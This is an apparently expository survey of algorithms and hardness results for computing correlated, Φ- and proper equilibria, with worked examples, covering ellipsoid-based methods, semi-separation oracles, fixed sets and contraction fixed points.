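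The cuts therefore never contradict one another. If every player has weight qθ for switching from out to in and (1 − q)θ for switching back, the cut for a given p becomes 3(1 − 3p²)(q − p)θ ≥ 1. This holds for large enough θ unless p equals q exactly. A cut with p = 0.577 rules out these weights only up to a θ of about 785,000. More cuts push the remaining solutions to larger θ without eliminating them.

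The error was in the volume argument. Once the ellipsoid is small enough, the method has shown that the starting ball contains no full-dimensional set of solutions. For the original dual, the length of the coefficients guarantees that this ball is large enough. The averaged constraints have longer coefficients, so their solutions may lie outside it. Enlarging the ball does not help, because it allows larger weights, which require more digits in the stationary distributions. The coefficients then become longer and require an even larger ball.

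Stein and colleagues also gave an approximate version that limits all weights to the range from 0 to 1/ε, where the volume argument is sound. Any solution that satisfies the cuts must then have very large weights, so some mixture of the collected distributions violates the incentive constraints by at most ε. The running time is polynomial in log(1/ε). They withdrew the preprint within two weeks, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw.

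### Cuts from single profiles

Every game with rational payoffs has a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, because linear inequalities define the set of correlated equilibria. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (preprint 2010, article 2015), showed how to find one in polynomial time. They kept the ellipsoid method and the Markov chains from the earlier algorithm and changed only the oracle.

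If the average weighted gain over a product distribution is zero, at least one profile has a weighted gain of zero or less. That profile's constraint fails at y, so it can serve as the cut. Their "purified" oracle finds such a profile without searching through all of them, by fixing the players' actions one at a time. For each player, it computes the average weighted gain given each possible action and picks an action for which the average is not positive. Such an action always exists because the previous average was a weighted average of these. Each step needs only expected payoffs under product distributions, which the polynomial expectation property makes computable in polynomial time.

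In the three-player game, suppose that all weights are 1, so every player is in with probability ½. The oracle proceeds as follows:

| Player | Average gain if in | Average gain if out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | in |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | out |
| 3 | −4 | 1 | in |

The result is (in, out, in), which treats the players differently even though the query treated them the same. One cut is enough in this game because no non-negative weights satisfy the constraint for this profile, which is itself an equilibrium. In games without a pure equilibrium, the algorithm has to mix several profiles.

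Every cut is now one of the dual's original constraints, so the coefficients do not grow, and the ball and stopping volume for the full dual also work for the list of cuts. However, a set of small volume may be flat rather than empty, so Jiang and Leyton-Brown raise the right-hand side of every cut from 1 to some ρ > 1. If any weights satisfied the stronger cuts, all slightly larger weights would satisfy the original ones and fill a small cube with positive volume. The stronger cuts are therefore contradictory, and their multipliers give an exact equilibrium.

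The output is also simpler than a mixture of product distributions. A corner of the final programme has at most as many nonzero variables as there are constraints, so the equilibrium uses at most

1 + Σ_p |S_p|(|S_p| − 1)

profiles, where |S_p| is the number of player p's actions. For 30 players with two actions each, the mediator needs at most 61 of the 1.07 billion profiles. The proven bound on the number of ellipsoid steps grows with the sixth power of the number of dual variables. That is polynomial but far from practical, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown did not try to tighten it.

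### Actions that nobody can list

The dual has a weight for every pair of actions, so each player's actions must be few enough to list. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden say that games meeting this condition are of polynomial type. Blotto does not meet it, and neither does a congestion game in which drivers choose among all the paths through a road network. In 2008 they asked whether correlated equilibria could be computed in games like these two, and noted that no standard technique handles a linear programme with exponentially many variables and exponentially many constraints.

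Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, study games in which each player picks a point in a general polytope defined by a short list of inequalities, and payoffs are linear in each player's choice. They prove that finding a correlated equilibrium to exponentially small error is PPAD-hard, even with a constant number of players, if the output must be a list of polynomially many profiles. For games in tree form, such as card games, the complexity was still open when Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) revised *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* in November.

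An extensive-form correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion that is easier to compute in game trees. The mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the point where it applies. Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted ellipsoid against hope to this notion in 2008. Their cuts were also averages, so they had the same flaw. Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired this algorithm too, by fixing one decision point at a time instead of one player at a time.

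### Finding the best equilibrium

Some correlated equilibria are much better than others. In chicken, their total payoff ranges from 4 to 20/3. The worst equilibrium gives probability ⅓ to each profile except (Stop, Stop), and the best gives ⅓ to each profile except the crash. The ellipsoid against hope algorithm returns whichever equilibrium its cuts produce, regardless of total payoff.

To maximise the total payoff w(s) = Σ_p u_p(s), the programme needs w as its objective and the condition Σ x(s) = 1. The dual then becomes

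minimise t subject to y ≥ 0 and w(s) − G(s, y) ≤ t for every profile s,

where G(s, y) is the weighted gain from deviating at s. Unlike the earlier dual, this one is feasible. To separate a point (y, t), an oracle must find a profile at which w(s) − G(s, y) exceeds t. The Markov chains make the average of G zero, but give no control over the average of w, so they may not find such a profile even if one exists. When y = 0, the oracle has to decide whether any profile has a total payoff above t, which is already NP-hard in many games.

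Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, call w(s) − G(s, y) the deviation-adjusted social welfare. It is the total payoff of profile s, minus the weighted gain from each profitable deviation, plus the weighted loss from each unprofitable one. They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm can maximise this quantity over profiles for any nonnegative weights y, the ellipsoid method finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time. For any such weights, the maximum is an upper bound on the total payoff of a correlated equilibrium, and the best weights make the bound exact.

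In chicken, put a price of ⅔ on each driver's switch from Stop to Go and no price on the reverse:

| Profile | Total payoff | Weighted gain | Adjusted welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, Stop | 8 | 4/3 | 20/3 |
| Stop, Go | 6 | −2/3 | 20/3 |
| Go, Stop | 6 | −2/3 | 20/3 |
| Go, Go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 20/3, so no correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff. The best equilibrium uses exactly the three profiles that tie for the maximum.

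### Easy and hard games for optimisation

The adjusted problem is often no harder than finding the profile with the largest total payoff. In a graphical game, a player's payoff and gain from switching depend only on the actions of that player and their neighbours, so adjusting the payoffs gives another graphical game on the same network. If the network is a tree, or close to one, a dynamic programme finds the best profile.

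Polymatrix games on trees work in the same way. Starting from the leaves, each player calculates the best total for their branch given each of their own actions, and passes these totals to the next player towards the root. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's framework matters here because the earlier method for graphical games needs a full payoff table for each player. If a central player faces 50 others and everyone has two actions, the central player's table has 2⁵¹ entries, whereas 400 numbers describe the polymatrix game.

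Anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, are also tractable. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden go through every possible combination of numbers of players choosing each action. The number of combinations is polynomial in the length of the payoff tables, and for each one a minimum-cost flow finds the best assignment of players to actions.

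The adjustment does not preserve the form of congestion games. A driver's payoff depends on the number of cars on the chosen road, but the gain from switching also depends on the number on the other road. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden list finding the best correlated equilibrium as NP-hard for congestion games, general polymatrix games, scheduling games and graphical games on networks that are far from trees, although finding some correlated equilibrium is easy in all of them.

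Their proof for graphical games encodes a logical formula as a game. A player for each variable chooses true or false and always gets 0. A player for each clause picks one of the variables in it and gets 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. If some assignment satisfies the formula, there is an equilibrium in which every clause player gets 1, since no player can gain by deviating. Otherwise, every distribution over profiles has a lower total payoff. Computing the highest total payoff in equilibrium therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

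The general case remains hard even when approximation is allowed. In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a game has a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than its worst one. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player can only choose between always obeying the recommendation and committing to a fixed action before hearing it. They proved the same result for correlated equilibria.

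Barman and Ligett start with a game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any profile has a total payoff of at least T. They change the payoffs so that each of the n players gets an equal share of the total, and they give everyone an extra action. If only one player chooses it, that player gets T/n. If several do, each of them gets ε/n, where ε is less than T but at least T/n. In both cases the other players get 0. Everyone choosing the extra action is an equilibrium with a total payoff of ε. If some original profile reaches T, the one with the highest total is also an equilibrium, and its total is greater than ε. If none does, every player always prefers the extra action, so no other equilibrium exists.

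They also found that an algorithm that maximises the adjusted welfare to within a small additive error can be used to find an approximate correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best. A multiplicative guarantee would not be enough, since adjusted welfare can be negative even when all payoffs are positive. Barman and Ligett give such an algorithm for aggregative games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of competing firms.

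## Good-enough responses instead of best responses, 2024 to 2026

Finding some correlated equilibrium is often easy even when finding the best one is NP-hard, because the two tasks use different subroutines. Finding the best equilibrium requires a profile that maximises the adjusted welfare. The repaired 2008 algorithm, which finds some equilibrium, needs only a profile whose weighted gain from deviating is at most zero. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, Farina and Pipis (2024) used this difference to build a general method that also works when the players have too many pure strategies to list.

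### The Correlator and the Deviator

In a polyhedral game, each player chooses a point in a polytope, and every payoff is linear in each player's choice when the others' choices are fixed. Card games in tree form are an example.

For each player p, fix a set Φ_p of maps from the player's strategy polytope to itself. A mediator draws a profile s of pure strategies from a distribution μ and tells each player their own part. The distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if no player gains on average by applying an allowed map to every recommendation:

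E[u_p(s)] ≥ E[u_p(φ(s_p), s₋p)] for every player p and every φ in Φ_p.

A larger set of maps gives a stricter equilibrium:

| Allowed maps | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Constant maps, which ignore the recommendation | coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Linear maps | linear correlated equilibrium |
| All maps | correlated equilibrium |

When a player has a short list of actions, a linear map is a table of probabilities for switching from action i to action j, so linear maps are enough to give the ordinary correlated equilibrium. In game trees they give something weaker than correlated equilibrium. In the earlier card game, a plan specifies what to do with each of 13 cards. "Bet with a king if the plan is to call with a queen" is a linear map, because it copies one coordinate of the plan to another. "Bet with a king if the plan is to call with both a queen and a jack" is not linear, because it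 needs the product of two coordinates.

Farina and Pipis follow Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler in treating the search for an equilibrium as a zero-sum game. The Correlator picks the distribution μ, and the Deviator picks one allowed map for every player. The Correlator's payoff is the players' total loss from deviating,

Σ_p E[u_p(s) − u_p(φ_p(s_p), s₋p)].

The Deviator can always keep the Correlator's payoff at zero by changing nothing, and the Correlator can guarantee at least zero by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The value of the game between them is therefore zero, and μ guarantees this value if and only if μ is a Φ-equilibrium.

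The Correlator's strategy has far more coordinates than the Deviator's. If ten players each have a strategy polytope like the one in the card game, with 52 coordinates and 1,594,323 corners, there are about 10⁶² profiles for the Correlator to mix. A linear map for one player is a 52-by-52 table, so the Deviator's strategy, with one table per player, has only 27,040 coordinates.

### A reply that reaches the threshold

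Farina and Pipis use a good-enough-response oracle, which takes the Deviator's strategy y and returns any Correlator reply x whose payoff xᵀAy is at least the value of the game, where A is the payoff matrix. This requires less than a best-response oracle, which must return the Correlator's best reply to y.

In the earlier game with one guard and targets worth 3, 2 and 1, the guard can hold the expected loss to 1.2. Against an attack with probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), guarding the first or third target gives a loss of 1.0, and guarding the second gives 1.2. Guarding the second target is not a best response, but it is good enough because the loss does not exceed 1.2. Against a uniform attack, only guarding the first target is good enough, since guarding the second or third gives a loss of 4/3 or 5/3.

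By the minimax theorem, if every y has some good-enough reply, then a single mixture of replies is good enough against every y. To find that mixture, the algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on a programme with no solution:

find y, a positive multiple of a Deviator strategy, such that xᵀAy ≤ −1 for every x.

At each query point y, a separation oracle for the Deviator's set first checks whether y, after scaling, belongs to the set, and returns a cut if it does not. If it does, the good-enough oracle returns an x with xᵀAy ≥ 0, so y violates the constraint for that x. As in the 2008 algorithm, the x's collected this way are enough to prove infeasibility, and an ordinary linear programme finds a mixture of them with a payoff of at least zero against every Deviator strategy.

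Let N be the number of the Deviator's coordinates and φ a bound on the number of bits in any inequality used by the method. Farina and Pipis prove that O(N⁷φ) oracle calls suffice and that the answer mixes at most N replies. The bound does not depend on the size of the Correlator's strategy set, provided that each reply has a short description. The exponent comes from the flat-polytope version of the ellipsoid method, which may restart N times and shrinks each ellipsoid to a volume of about 2 to the power −N⁵φ. With 27,040 coordinates, N⁷ is about 10³¹, so the result shows that a polynomial algorithm exists but does not provide a practical one.

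The method uses the value of the game as its threshold, so the value must be known in advance. This is rarely the case for a zero-sum game, but the value of the game against the Deviator is always zero.

### Fixed points as replies

The Correlator replies to the Deviator's maps φ₁, …, φₙ by finding, for each player p, a strategy x_p that is a fixed point of φ_p. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists, and for a linear map it is the solution of a linear programme. The players then draw their pure strategies independently, each from a mixture that averages to x_p.

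Since φ_p is linear and does not change the average draw x_p, applying it to every draw leaves the average at x_p. The payoff is linear in player p's strategy and the other players draw independently, so the deviation does not change p's expected payoff. Every term in the Correlator's payoff is therefore zero. In a game with listed actions, the fixed point x_p is the stationary distribution of the Markov chain from the 2008 algorithm.

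An exact equilibrium also needs replies that are single profiles, for the same reason as in the repaired algorithm. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed the players' actions one player at a time, trying every action, but a player in a card game has too many plans to try. Farina and Pipis use the 1981 decomposition to write x_p, which has d_p coordinates, as a mixture of at most d_p + 1 corners. At least one of these corners keeps the Correlator's payoff at zero or above.

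The algorithm requires three things:

- a separation oracle for each player's strategy polytope;
- a separation oracle for each set of allowed linear maps;
- a way to compute each player's expected payoff gradient when the other players randomise independently.

The algorithm then returns an exact Φ-equilibrium that uses at most N = Σ d_p² profiles. In game trees, a polynomial number of equations with coefficients 0, 1 and −1 describes the linear maps, so the algorithm finds exact linear correlated equilibria in polynomial time. Farina and Pipis had left open in 2023 whether this was possible.

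### Best responding is NP-hard

The weaker oracle matters because, in general, the Correlator can't compute a best response in polynomial time unless P = NP. Farina and Pipis start from a known way of encoding a logical formula as a two-player game tree. A profile in which the players' payoffs add up to 2 corresponds to a satisfying assignment, and in every other profile they add up to at most 2(1 − 1/n).

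They add an opening question that asks each player whether to play. If either player refuses, both get 0. If the Deviator chooses the constant maps that make each player refuse, deviating always gives 0, so the Correlator's payoff is the total payoff of the recommended profile. A best response would then find the profile with the largest total, which would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

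A good-enough response only needs a payoff of zero. The fixed point of "always refuse" is to refuse, so the Correlator recommends that both players refuse, which achieves this payoff without any search.

### When the Deviator's set is hard to separate

The method still needs to recognise the Deviator's legal strategies, which means checking whether a linear map φ sends a polytope P into itself. This is easy if P has a short list of corners, because the algorithm only has to check that φ sends each corner into P. It is also easy if P has a short list of inequalities, because for each inequality aᵀx ≤ b the algorithm can maximise aᵀφ(x) over P and check that the maximum is at most b.

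Some strategy polytopes have neither list, including the perfect matchings of a general graph. In *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*, Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved that oracle access to a convex set does not always allow an algorithm to separate over its linear self-maps. Their hard case uses a ball in d dimensions and the same ball with a small cap cut off by a flat cut. The map x ↦ −0.9x sends the whole ball into itself. If the cap begins at distance 0.8 from the centre, the map does not send the cut ball into itself, because it sends the point opposite the cap into the missing cap. Only a query inside the cap can distinguish the two sets, and in high dimensions the cap could be in any of exponentially many non-overlapping places.

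They therefore replace the separation oracle with a semi-separation oracle. Given any map φ(x) = Mx + b, the oracle returns one of two things: a fixed point of φ inside P, or a linear inequality that every self-map of P satisfies and φ violates. It never decides whether φ is a self-map. It works as follows:

1. Minimise ‖φ(x) − x‖² over P. This is a convex problem, so oracle access to P is enough. If the minimum is zero, return the minimiser, which is a fixed point.
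2. Otherwise let u be the displacement φ(x) − x at the minimiser. The displacements over all of P form a convex set, and u is its nearest point to the origin, so φ moves every point of P some distance in the direction u.
3. Find the point z of P that lies furthest in the direction u. A self-map ψ cannot move z any further that way, so uᵀψ(z) ≤ uᵀz. The map φ violates this inequality, which is linear in the entries of ψ.

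Suppose P is the unit disc and the query is φ(x) = x/2 + (1, 0). Its only fixed point is (2, 0), outside the disc. The displacement φ(x) − x is (1 − x₁/2, −x₂/2). Within the disc, it is shortest at (1, 0), where it equals (½, 0), so u = (½, 0). The furthest point of the disc in that direction is (1, 0). A self-map ψ(x) = M′x + b′ must keep the first coordinate of ψ(1, 0) at 1 or below, which gives the cut M′₁₁ + b′₁ ≤ 1. The query violates this cut because its left side is 1.5.

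| Map on the unit disc | Is it a self-map? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ↦ −x/2 | yes | fixed point (0, 0) |
| x ↦ 2x | no | fixed point (0, 0) |
| x ↦ x/2 + (1, 0) | no | cut M′₁₁ + b′₁ ≤ 1 |

The oracle accepts x ↦ 2x, although this map sends points near the disc's boundary outside the disc. The accepted maps do not form a convex set. On the interval from −1 to 1, the maps 3x − 2 and −x − 2 have the fixed points 1 and −1, but their average, x − 2, has none. The "weird" oracle that Cai and colleagues built for auctions had the same defect.

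### Why accepting an illegal deviation does no harm

For a full query, the algorithm takes a candidate y with one map for each player and runs the semi-separation oracle on every map. If some map has no fixed point, its cut separates y from the Deviator's set. If all the maps have fixed points, the Correlator replies with the corresponding independent strategies. The payoff xᵀAy is then exactly zero, because each map leaves its player's average strategy unchanged. Since xᵀAy is linear in the entries of the maps, it is defined even for maps that lead outside the strategy sets.

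The algorithm stays correct even when a query is illegal. A cut removes only illegal maps, and a reply x removes only points y with xᵀAy ≥ 0, where x is already good enough. Every legal deviation that the ellipsoid method has discarded is therefore covered by one of the collected replies. The replies are always valid distributions because the fixed points lie inside the strategy sets.

When the method stops, the last ellipsoid is too small to contain a ball of radius ε/B, where B bounds the length of xᵀA. Any legal deviation still inside it is therefore within ε/B of a point that some reply covers, and that reply has a payoff of at least −ε against the deviation. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of the replies has a payoff of at least −ε against every legal deviation.

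To find this mixture, the algorithm must again avoid separating over the legal maps. It uses the larger region bounded by the starting ball and the cuts, which has an explicit description. The guarantee covers that whole region, including some illegal deviations.

For n players with convex strategy sets of dimensions d₁, …, dₙ, the algorithm finds a linear correlated equilibrium with error ε in time polynomial in Σ dᵢ and log(1/ε). The running time also depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the outer and inner radii of each strategy set. The output is approximate because the sets may be curved.

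Daskalakis and colleagues also use the oracle for learning. A player's linear swap regret is what the player would have gained by applying the best linear self-map to all past choices. Computing this regret for a given history is intractable in general, since it means optimising over the self-maps, but their learning algorithm keeps it below a constant times d⁴√T over T rounds. In each round, the algorithm works with a simple region that contains all self-maps and cuts the region down until the map it chooses has a fixed point.

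### Maps with more coefficients

For nonlinear maps, even fixed points are hard to find. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with expected fixed points. An expected fixed point of φ is a distribution of x for which the average of φ(x) − x is zero. For example, the map on the interval from 0 to 1 that sends every number below ½ to 1 and all others to 0 has no fixed point, but choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives an average of ½ both before and after the map.

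Applying φ repeatedly from any starting point x gives a sequence x, φ(x), φ(φ(x)), …. The average displacement over T terms is the difference between the last image and the starting point, divided by T, so about 1/ε steps give an error of ε. To get an exponentially small error in polynomial time, Zhang and colleagues use another game, in which one player picks a point x, the other picks a direction y with coordinates between −1 and 1, and the payoff is yᵀ(φ(x) − x).

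A good-enough reply to y is the point x of the strategy set that minimises yᵀx. If φ(x) is also in the set, yᵀφ(x) cannot be smaller than yᵀx, so the payoff is at least zero. In the example above, the reply to y = 1 is x = 0 and the reply to y = −1 is x = 1, and the final mixture gives each reply probability ½.

If instead φ(x) lies outside the strategy set, the run stops, and an inequality separating φ(x) from the set gives a cut that all self-maps satisfy and φ violates. The procedure is therefore a semi-separation oracle for arbitrary functions, and it runs in time polynomial in the dimension d and log(1/ε). The algorithm for equilibria runs the ellipsoid method on an infeasible programme and calls this oracle for every player at every step, so each step contains further ellipsoid runs.

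The allowed maps have the form φ(x) = K·m(x) + c, where m is a fixed list of functions of x and the Deviator chooses the coefficients K and c. If the players' maps have k coefficients in total, the algorithm finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of players, k and log(1/ε). For polynomials of a fixed degree, k is polynomial in d. A player with 52 coordinates has 2,756 coefficients for linear maps with a constant term and 74,412 for quadratic ones. Quadratic maps include the deviation that depends on the plan for both the queen and the jack.

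Zhang and colleagues also show that a player learning against an adversary may need at least √k/4 rounds to bring the average regret down to ε, unless the number of rounds needed is already exponential in a small power of 1/ε. They have no matching lower bound for computing an equilibrium, where an algorithm can choose how all the players play.

### Outside games

Many equilibrium problems outside game theory, such as traffic on a congested network, take the form of a variational inequality. Given a convex set X and a function F, the problem is to find a point x in X such that F(x)ᵀ(x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X. This is intractable in general, even when F is linear and a constant error is allowed.

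Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, look for a distribution of x instead, with

E[F(x)ᵀ(φ(x) − x)] ≥ −ε for every φ in Φ.

If Φ contains all the linear maps from X to itself, a membership oracle for X is enough to solve the problem in time polynomial in the dimension and the logarithm of 1/ε and of the largest value of F. The algorithm replies to a map φ with a fixed point of φ, which makes the left side zero, and the semi-separation oracle handles the other maps. F need not be continuous. X need not be a product of separate sets for each player, so the method also covers games in which one player's choice restricts another's.

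The extension to nonlinear maps fails here. Suppose Φ contains a single quadratic map φ and F(x) = x − φ(x). The left side is then minus the average of ‖φ(x) − x‖², so the distribution must include an approximate fixed point of φ. Finding one is PPAD-hard even for a constant error. Expected fixed points don't help because F depends on the same random x as the displacement, so the average of their product need not factor into the product of their averages. It does factor in a polyhedral game, where a player's gradient depends only on the other players' independent draws.

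### All possible deviations

Anagnostides and colleagues worked out the limits of this progress in 2026. For full correlated equilibria, where every map is allowed, they relax fixed points to what they call fixed sets. A fixed set of f is a finite set S in which every point is an average of points f(s), with s in S. A fixed point is a fixed set with one element.

Two players each pick a point of the cube [0, 1]ᵈ. The first picks x and gets −‖x − y‖², and the second picks y and gets −‖y − f(x)‖². In a correlated equilibrium, the first player's best response to a recommended x is the average of y given that recommendation, so x must equal that average. Likewise, each recommended y must equal the average of f(x) given y. Every recommended x is therefore an average of values of f at recommended points, and the recommended points form a fixed set.

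Anagnostides and colleagues prove that approximate fixed sets are as hard to find as fixed points. Part of the proof replaces f with the slower map f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x). Suppose that k points form a cycle under f_α. Each step is at most α long in their measure of distance, so all k points lie within kα of each other. The displacements f(x) − x add up to zero around the cycle. If f can't change quickly, they are also nearly equal, so each is nearly zero and every point of the cycle is close to a fixed point. General fixed sets can average over many points, so the full proof runs several copies of f at different speeds at once and uses the fact that the same averaging weights must work for all of them.

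Even an error of 1/dᶜ, for some constant c, is therefore PPAD-hard to reach in these games if the output can list only polynomially many profiles. An algorithm that learns about the game by evaluating payoffs needs a number of evaluations exponential in d/log d. The restriction on the list matters because applying f repeatedly yields a fixed set with error ε and about 1/ε points.

Between linear maps and all maps, the outcome depends on the payoffs. If each payoff is concave in the player's own choice instead of linear, the gradient depends on that choice, as in the variational inequalities above. The known results for computing an equilibrium are these:

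| Allowed maps | Payoffs linear in each player's choice | Payoffs concave in each player's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| Polynomially many coefficients | polynomial | polynomial in 1/ε; polynomial in log(1/ε) if payoffs are quadratic |
| All | PPAD-hard for polytopes, open for game trees | PPAD-hard |

In the middle row, Anagnostides and colleagues also show that for general concave payoffs, reaching an exponentially small error is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of an arbitrary contraction. A contraction is a map for which the distance between the images of any two points is at most λ times the distance between the points, for some fixed λ < 1.

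### Fixed points of contractions

A contraction f multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some λ < 1. It has exactly one fixed point x*, and applying f repeatedly converges to it, but this can take billions of rounds if λ is 1 − 10⁻⁹. The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm should depend on λ only through the logarithm of 1/(1 − λ). Whether such an algorithm is known depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ_p distance between two points is the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ, and an efficient algorithm for even p has been known since July 2026.

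One way to obtain such an algorithm is to run the ellipsoid method on the powers of the unknown coordinates. Since the sum of (xᵢ − x*ᵢ)ᵖ is a convex function of x, and f reduces it by a factor of at least λᵖ, every point x satisfies

Σ (xᵢ − x*ᵢ)ᵖ⁻¹ (xᵢ − fᵢ(x)) ≥ (1 − λᵖ)/p · Σ (xᵢ − x*ᵢ)ᵖ.

For p = 2, the left side is linear in x*, so evaluating f at the centre of the ellipsoid gives a cut through the centre. For p = 4, it contains the cubes

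(xᵢ − x*ᵢ)³ = xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ²x*ᵢ + 3xᵢ(x*ᵢ)² − (x*ᵢ)³,

which are linear in the three numbers x*ᵢ, (x*ᵢ)² and (x*ᵢ)³. The algorithm treats these as separate variables, so a problem in d dimensions has d(p − 1) variables.

Given candidate values a, b and c for the three powers of a coordinate, the algorithm solves t³ − 3at² + 3bt − c = 0 and uses a real root t as that coordinate of x. A polynomial of odd degree always has a real root, so this works even if the candidates are not the powers of any number. At the resulting x, the left side of the inequality is zero for the candidate values and positive for the true powers, unless x is already the fixed point. One evaluation of f therefore gives either the fixed point or a cut.

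If f is defined only on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, it can be extended by moving each coordinate of x to the nearest value in [0, 1] before applying f, and the extended function is still a contraction. The cuts remove no part of a small ball around the true powers of the coordinates of x* until some query comes within distance δ of x*, so the number of evaluations is polynomial in d, p, log(1/δ) and log(1/(1 − λ)). With odd p, the corresponding terms also depend on the sign of xᵢ − x*ᵢ, which is not a polynomial in x*ᵢ.

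### Proper equilibria, where the response is the obstacle

Some equilibrium concepts require more than a best response, so accepting good-enough responses does not help with them. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, assumes that players make mistakes but make worse ones less often. In an ε-proper profile, each player uses every pure strategy with positive probability, and if one strategy earns less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. A player's response therefore has to rank all the pure strategies.

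Hardness results from February 2026 concern proper equilibria in polytope games. An example on a directed graph with n vertices already shows the difficulty. A strategy of player 1 assigns a non-negative amount to every edge, so that the amounts add up to 1 and the flow into each vertex equals the flow out. These strategies form a polytope described by a short list of constraints. Its corners are the simple cycles, with 1/k on each edge of a cycle that has k edges.

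Player 1's loss is the amount on one particular edge e. Any cycle that avoids e is a best response. Among the responses that are not best responses, the longest cycle through e has the smallest loss, because a cycle through e with k edges has a loss of 1/k. Finding it would determine whether the graph has a cycle through e that visits every vertex, which is NP-hard.

This also makes the equilibrium hard to find. We add two separate loops to the graph, one with cost 0 and one, called l, with cost 1/(n − ½). Player 2 chooses between a payoff of 0 and a payoff equal to the amount on e minus the amount on l.

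- If some cycle through e visits all n vertices, it costs 1/n, which is less than l costs. Player 1 therefore makes that mistake far more often than l, and player 2 prefers the second option.
- If no cycle through e does, every cycle through e costs at least 1/(n − 1), which is more than l costs. The mistake l is then far more frequent, and player 2 prefers 0.

Player 2's choice in a proper equilibrium therefore determines the answer to the NP-hard question. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game takes no computation, because player 1 can put everything on the free loop, and both of player 2's options then have a payoff of 0.
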